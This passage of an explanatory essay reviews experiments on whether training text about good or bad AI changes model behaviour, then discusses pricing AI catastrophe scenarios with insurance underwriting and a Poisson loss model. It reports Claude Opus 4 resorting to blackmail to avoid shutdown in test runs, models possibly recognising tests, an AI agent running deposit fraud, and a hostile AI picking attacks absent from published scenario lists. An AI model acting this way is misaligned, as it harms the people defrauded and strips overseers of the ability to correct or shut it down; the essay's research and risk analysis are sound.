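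The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered one acceptable and one harmful action. They had produced thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations for each of 2,671 questions, and none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread. The percentages are the share of harmful choices before any safety training.

| Text the model learned from | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
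|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories about bad AI, an average of about 2,800 documents per question, raised the rate of harmful choices by only six percentage points, and the effect didn't spread to the other questions. A law article of 20,000 words is about 27,000 tokens, or about 1/185,000 of the five billion tokens of these stories in the main stage of training.

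The filtering result is more worrying because it suggests that existing text about AI, taken together, makes models worse. But the filter flagged about 9% of the main training text, including much that had nothing to do with misconduct, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect was due to worst-case scenarios.

Afterwards, Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The model that had learned from stories of bad AI then made fewer harmful choices than the one that had learned from ordinary text. One possible explanation is that later training can correct harmful behaviour more easily if the model already represents that behaviour clearly. However, adding the stories only towards the end of the earlier training sometimes caused a lasting increase in harmful choices. The researchers ran each main version only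 once, and they tested choices between two written answers, which is very different from acting over many steps.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, comes closer to how agents behave. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of the documents about good AI, another on 230,000 about bad AI, and the third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but they received no safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

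On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the earlier experiment. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the versions did not differ significantly on average. In ordinary conversations, both versions trained on extra documents generally did as well as the third version or better, and on one test the version trained on documents about bad AI did best. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about the subject may have made it more prominent for the model. It also acknowledges that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, and that the models may have become better at recognising tests.

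Anthropic has said more about the dangers of fiction than its published experiments support. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers believed the source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes a longer technical post in which the researchers mention science fiction.

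Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* makes the more limited claim that the behaviour came largely from the model's initial training on text, and that later training failed to correct it. That text includes many human blackmailers as well as fictional machines. Anthropic also reports that training on documents about Claude's intended character, along with stories about admirable AI, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that such material helps, but it doesn't show that a lack of such material caused the blackmail.

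The findings conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's good-AI and bad-AI versions clearly differed on only two conversational tests. One of these was blackmail, where the good-AI version did better. Stories may matter most in situations that closely resemble their plots. If so, a scenario about deposit fraud might have some influence on an agent selling goods for deposits, and very little on agents doing other tasks.

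None of these experiments supports asking lawyers to stop publishing. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding stories about good AI worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and a developer can add them without anyone else's cooperation. Scenario writers can help by describing a second agent that considers the fraud and refuses. Many of the most effective documents in the experiment had a similar plot. A lawyer needs an honest agent in the scenario anyway, to check that the rule doesn't punish it.

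### Separating the writer from the underwriter

Someone who invents a scenario usually wants other people to take it seriously, and so is poorly placed to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write the scenarios and independent insurance underwriters estimate how often each kind of event will happen and how much it will cost. Decision-makers would then use the combined estimates.

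The proposal divides catastrophes into three classes: those that have happened, those that have been described in a scenario but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined, which Carpenter and colleagues label *solus Deus scit* ("God alone knows"). Writing a scenario moves an event out of the third class, so that underwriters can price it.

The model for this is an exercise under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined attack. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb explodes in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. It contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The insurers estimate the damage to property, the cost of interrupted business and the claims for injured workers. Although no such attack has happened,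 they can estimate these losses because they know which buildings they cover in Atlanta and roughly how many people work in them.

The proposed version for AI works in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed scenario. It says who does what and in what order, and ideally includes a point at which a different action would have prevented the loss.
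2. Underwriters estimate the frequency and cost of the event.
3. They also revise their estimates for real events as new ones occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and begins another round.

The turning point in the scenario is particularly useful to a lawmaker. In the deposit fraud, it might be when a payment firm releases the buyers' money, because a rule could stop the loss there.

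Separating the two jobs lets the writers be as alarming as they like, since the underwriters can judge the event very unlikely. This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues show that if both groups are too anxious, a single frightening scenario could raise the total enough for a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason.

Another limitation of the Atlanta exercise is that insurers only have to estimate what the attack would cost. The proposal also needs an estimate of how often such attacks happen, and for an unprecedented AI catastrophe, frequency is harder to estimate than cost.

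Knowing the exact street corner where a bomb goes off helps an insurer calculate the loss, but the chance of a bomb on that corner at exactly 11 a.m. is practically zero. So the underwriters have to estimate the frequency of a whole class of events, such as radioactive bombs in American cities, and use Atlanta as an example of the loss. If the agency later writes a scenario about Chicago and adds a second frequency for the same class, it will count the same risk twice.

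### What the numbers can do

The estimates go into a compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes by that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and one arrival doesn't make the next any more or less likely. If ξ is the mean loss per catastrophe, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ.

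Suppose underwriters expect a certain kind of attack by AI agents once in 50 years, with a mean loss of 50 billion dollars. Then the annual rate λ is 0.02, and the expected loss is 0.02 × 50 billion = 1 billion dollars a year. No actual year will resemble this average, because about 98% of years have no attack and nearly all the others have a single attack that costs tens of billions.

The answer depends heavily on the guessed rate.

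| Guessed rate | Expected loss per year | Chance of no attack in the first ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 5 billion dollars | 37% |
| Once in 50 years | 1 billion dollars | 82% |
| Once in 200 years | 250 million dollars | 95% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 50 million dollars | 99% |

The expected loss varies by a factor of 100 across the guesses, and ten years without an attack would be weak evidence of which guess was right. Even if the true rate were once in 10 years, there would be a 37% chance of no attack in that time. The underwriters also have no claims from past attacks, and they lose nothing by being wrong unless they sell policies at the prices they set.

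The calculation can still help with a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs 300 million dollars a year and would halve the rate of attacks. It pays for itself if

½ × λ × 50 billion > 300 million,

which means that λ must be above 0.012, or about once in 83 years. Officials then have to decide only whether such attacks are likely to happen more often than that. People who disagree about whether the rate is once in 10 years or once in 50 can agree to buy the safeguard, although one group's expected loss is five times the other's.

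Carpenter and colleagues also use the model to argue that an analyst who ignores scenarios will underestimate the risk. If the analyst has a probability π of thinking of the imagined catastrophe unaided, the estimate falls short by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. With π at 20%, the analyst in the example would miss 800 million of the expected billion dollars. But the formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, and only experience can show whether that estimate is better than the analyst's. If the true rate is once in 1,000 years, the expected loss is 50 million dollars, and the analyst's 200 million is much closer to the truth than the underwriters' billion.

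The assumption that catastrophes arrive independently is also doubtful for software, because once one agent finds a weakness, others can exploit it within hours. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may come in clusters and say a more complicated model could allow for this.

Clustered attacks can bankrupt an insurance fund far more often than independent attacks with the same expected loss. Suppose that every attack costs 50 billion dollars and the fund holds 100 billion, so three attacks in one year would bankrupt it. If attacks are independent and happen once in 50 years on average, such a year comes about once in 760,000 years. If attacks instead always come in threes, once every 150 years, the expected loss is still 1 billion dollars a year, but the fund goes bankrupt once in 150 years.

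No model can estimate the cost of an event nobody has imagined. Scenario writers may keep inventing variations on events they already know, so their list gets longer without covering much more. Carpenter and colleagues recommend using teams with different backgrounds, but nobody can measure how many catastrophes are missing from the list.

A hostile AI could make this worse by choosing a form of attack that isn't on the list. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private for this reason, although that would make it harder for the teams to learn from each other. The example agent is a less demanding opponent because it only has to make money. If deposit fraud still pays after the scenario is published, the agent has no reason to try something more original.
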